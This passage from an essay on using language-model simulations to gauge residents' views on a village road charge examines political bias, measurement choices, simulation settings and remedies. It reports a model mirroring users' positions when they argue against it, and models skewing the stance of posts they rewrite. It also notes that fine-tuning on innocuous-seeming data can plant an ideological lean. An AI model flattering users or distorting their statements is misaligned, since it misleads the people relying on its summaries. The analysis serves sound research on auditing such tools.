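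Such a check is complicated because the bare model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel added that the question came from a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Attributing it to a progressive Democrat raised the share only to 85–93%, partly because there was less room to rise. When asked who was behind the question with no asker specified, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75% of the time they predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer. A planner who mentions what the council hopes to hear may therefore change the cleaners' answers. The check needs several askers, including one who opposes the charge.

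### Measuring the lean

Even the size of a model's bias depends on how someone measures it. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a *Washington Post* test in which chatbots answered political questions in at most 30 words. The model behind ChatGPT, GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a replication that removed one condition after another:

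| Conditions | GPT-5.5 answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| As in the *Post*'s test | about 80% |
| No word limit | 62.0% |
| No instructions about style at all | 34.0% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% |

One of the deleted instructions told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the replication suggests that the word "essay" may have prompted it to argue for one side. A word like that would be easy to overlook in a simulator's prompt. But the last row doesn't show that the model is neutral. When two other models rescored the same answers for which side they favoured, instead of which sides they mentioned, 72.6% leaned at least slightly left. A council's simulator could likewise list both sides' arguments about the road charge and still favour one side.

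### Who summarises, and who argues last

The rules of a simulated discussion give the designer more influence than they appear to. Speaking order and message length mattered in Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions, and the format matters too. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models both when a user asked for their opinion and when a user argued against them. Gemini 3.1 Pro mirrored the user's side on 21.1% of topics when asked for its opinion and on 86.8% when argued against. If a simulated haulier can argue but a simulated cleaner can only answer questions, the rules may have settled the outcome before the discussion starts.

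Many tools also use a model to tidy up what participants said. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested whether posts written by people kept their stance when models rewrote them. With GPT-5.6-luna, 18.8% of posts against feminism changed to being in favour, while fewer than 1% of posts in favour changed to being against. On the death penalty, 11.15% of supporting posts became opposing ones, and 1.58% of opposing posts became supporting ones. Most posts kept their stance, but the errors were so one-sided that a summary of a hundred statements could noticeably shift the balance of opinion.

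A reader can catch this last problem from a complete transcript by counting the positions before and after the summary. To check the other rules, the outsider has to rerun the discussion with the speaking order reversed or the roles exchanged.

### What the settings do to the answer

Designers also make dozens of technical choices that don't seem political. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter. The benchmark was 85 people who had answered two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning effort, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the questions were asked together or one at a time.

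The simulated correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78. Using settings they could defend, a researcher could have concluded either that people who believe in a just world strongly prefer white Americans or that they tend to prefer Black Americans. Small changes to the settings were enough to change the result. With its randomness set to 1, GPT-3.5 gave 0.24, close to the true correlation, but it gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

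The comparison is harsher than it should be because the sample has only 85 people. When Cummins split them into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulations were off by 0.26. So a simulation was about as good as asking 42 people. Asking more people reduces the human error, but adding personas doesn't make the results from different settings agree. The simulations that most often beat the human half used few or no personal details, so they would be useless for telling farmers from newcomers.

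Cummins then reran part of the 2023 version of Argyle and colleagues' silicon sampling study, which tested whether simulated answers to an election survey were related to one another in the same way as real answers. The original simulation matched the real pattern with a correlation of 0.72. Of 66 alternative settings, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The best of these settings was among the weaker performers in the test with two questionnaires, so researchers cannot rely on one setting for every study.

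Much of the variation in simulated preferences comes from the choice of model. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's answers quickly stabilized when the researchers repeated a question, but there was little agreement between models, even on the most likely choice. Changing the model affected the answers more than rewording the prompt did.

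Settings that sound careful can make a simulator less accurate. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), a test on Korean shoppers' purchases of instant noodles, telling models to reason explicitly made the spread of their answers less like that of the real shoppers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points out that a deployed model's behaviour can also change between versions without any announcement, while studies usually test only one version. If the council didn't record the exact version it used, an outsider may fail to reproduce its result because of an update rather than manipulation.

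### Remedies, and what they leave alone

Cummins recommends publishing the results under every plausible combination of settings, as a curve from lowest to highest. If the charge wins under 240 of 252 combinations, nobody can accuse the council of picking one that happened to favour it. If it wins under 130, the council shouldn't announce a winner. But the curve covers only the settings that somebody thought to vary. All 252 runs could use the same merged group of established residents, which would leave the farmers out of every run.

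If the council has some human answers, it could instead choose the settings that best match half of them and test those settings on the other half. Cummins also tried this. On the two questionnaires, the chosen settings missed the first half's correlation by 0.003 and the second half's by about 0.38. On the larger election survey, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method therefore needs a decent sample of real people, and matching their opinions still doesn't settle how to weigh one group against another.

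Letting affected people edit the categories and weights addresses the village's problem, since the farmers would insist on their own row. Luo and colleagues want this to happen before anyone builds the model. The arithmetic above supports them, because once the scores are known, newcomers have a reason to ask for three rows and every group has a reason to ask for a higher weight. Whoever chairs the meeting then has to rule on these requests, and so takes over part of the designer's power. Editing the table also doesn't change the opinions in the language model that fills it in.

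Using several models does reach those opinions if the models differ. In *Preserving Disagreement*, switching from one model to seven often changed the winner on housing. But if all the models lean the same way, averaging them keeps the lean. Most of the 25 models in a test by *The Economist* leaned left when they answered questions from a survey of American voters, according to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026). Adding models from other countries may help less than hoped. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports on a study in which models reflected the outlook of the companies and countries that built them, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds American values in Chinese models too. Models from different countries probably differ most on subjects their governments care about, such as Taiwan, and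 less on a road charge.

The last remedy is to report no overall winner. This removes the aggregation rule from the software, where few people would have noticed it, but the results still depend on the choice of options and groups and on the opinions built into the model. The reader also still needs a rule for choosing. A councillor who reads three columns and picks X has weighed the farmers against the newcomers, but doesn't have to explain how. A better report would name the winner under each of several rules. X wins if every resident counts equally, while Y wins if every group counts equally or if the worst-off group comes first. A councillor who chose X would then have to justify giving every resident equal weight.

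### The official's unspoken bias

Defenders of simulators reasonably reply that officials have always decided which groups to consult and whose complaints to take seriously, and that their own leanings affect these choices without being disclosed. An outsider can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only "cleaner" to "consultant", and measure how the answers differ. Nobody can run this test on the head of the transport department, who may not know whether they favour one occupation over the other.

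Developers can also work to reduce a measured bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that political bias was 30% lower in GPT-5 than in the company's earlier models, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training for even-handedness and a test of it on six models. Simulator builders can fine-tune a model themselves. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), GPT-4.1 represented Democrats' answers better than Republicans' by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on right-leaning material about economics cut this gap to 0.008 or less.

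The same experiment shows why the reply is only partly right. Left-leaning material about economics raised the gap to about 0.073, and left-leaning material about music raised it to 0.076 and shifted the model's answers on gun policy and inequality. People who can remove a bias can therefore also add one, using training data that needn't mention the policy in question. Correcting a bias also requires a target. Equal distance from Democrats and Republicans is a reasonable target for an American chatbot, but it does nothing to ensure that a simulator weighs night cleaners fairly against hauliers. Many scholars quoted or summarised by Schaul doubt that any neutral point exists, because a middle position is still a position and tends to help the stronger side.

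The model's bias is easier to correct than an official's only if people outside the council can run the model. If the prompts are secret and the supplier updates the software every month, residents are better off with the official, whom they can at least question at a public meeting. A popular simulator would also repeat its bias in every town that buys it, while an official's prejudice affects only one.

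The official who commissions the simulation brings both biases to it, so the council doesn't have to choose between them. Before the officials see any output, the council could ask them to write down how they would score the charge for each group and which aggregation rule they think is fair. Residents could then compare those answers with the simulator's table and ask about every row where the two disagree.
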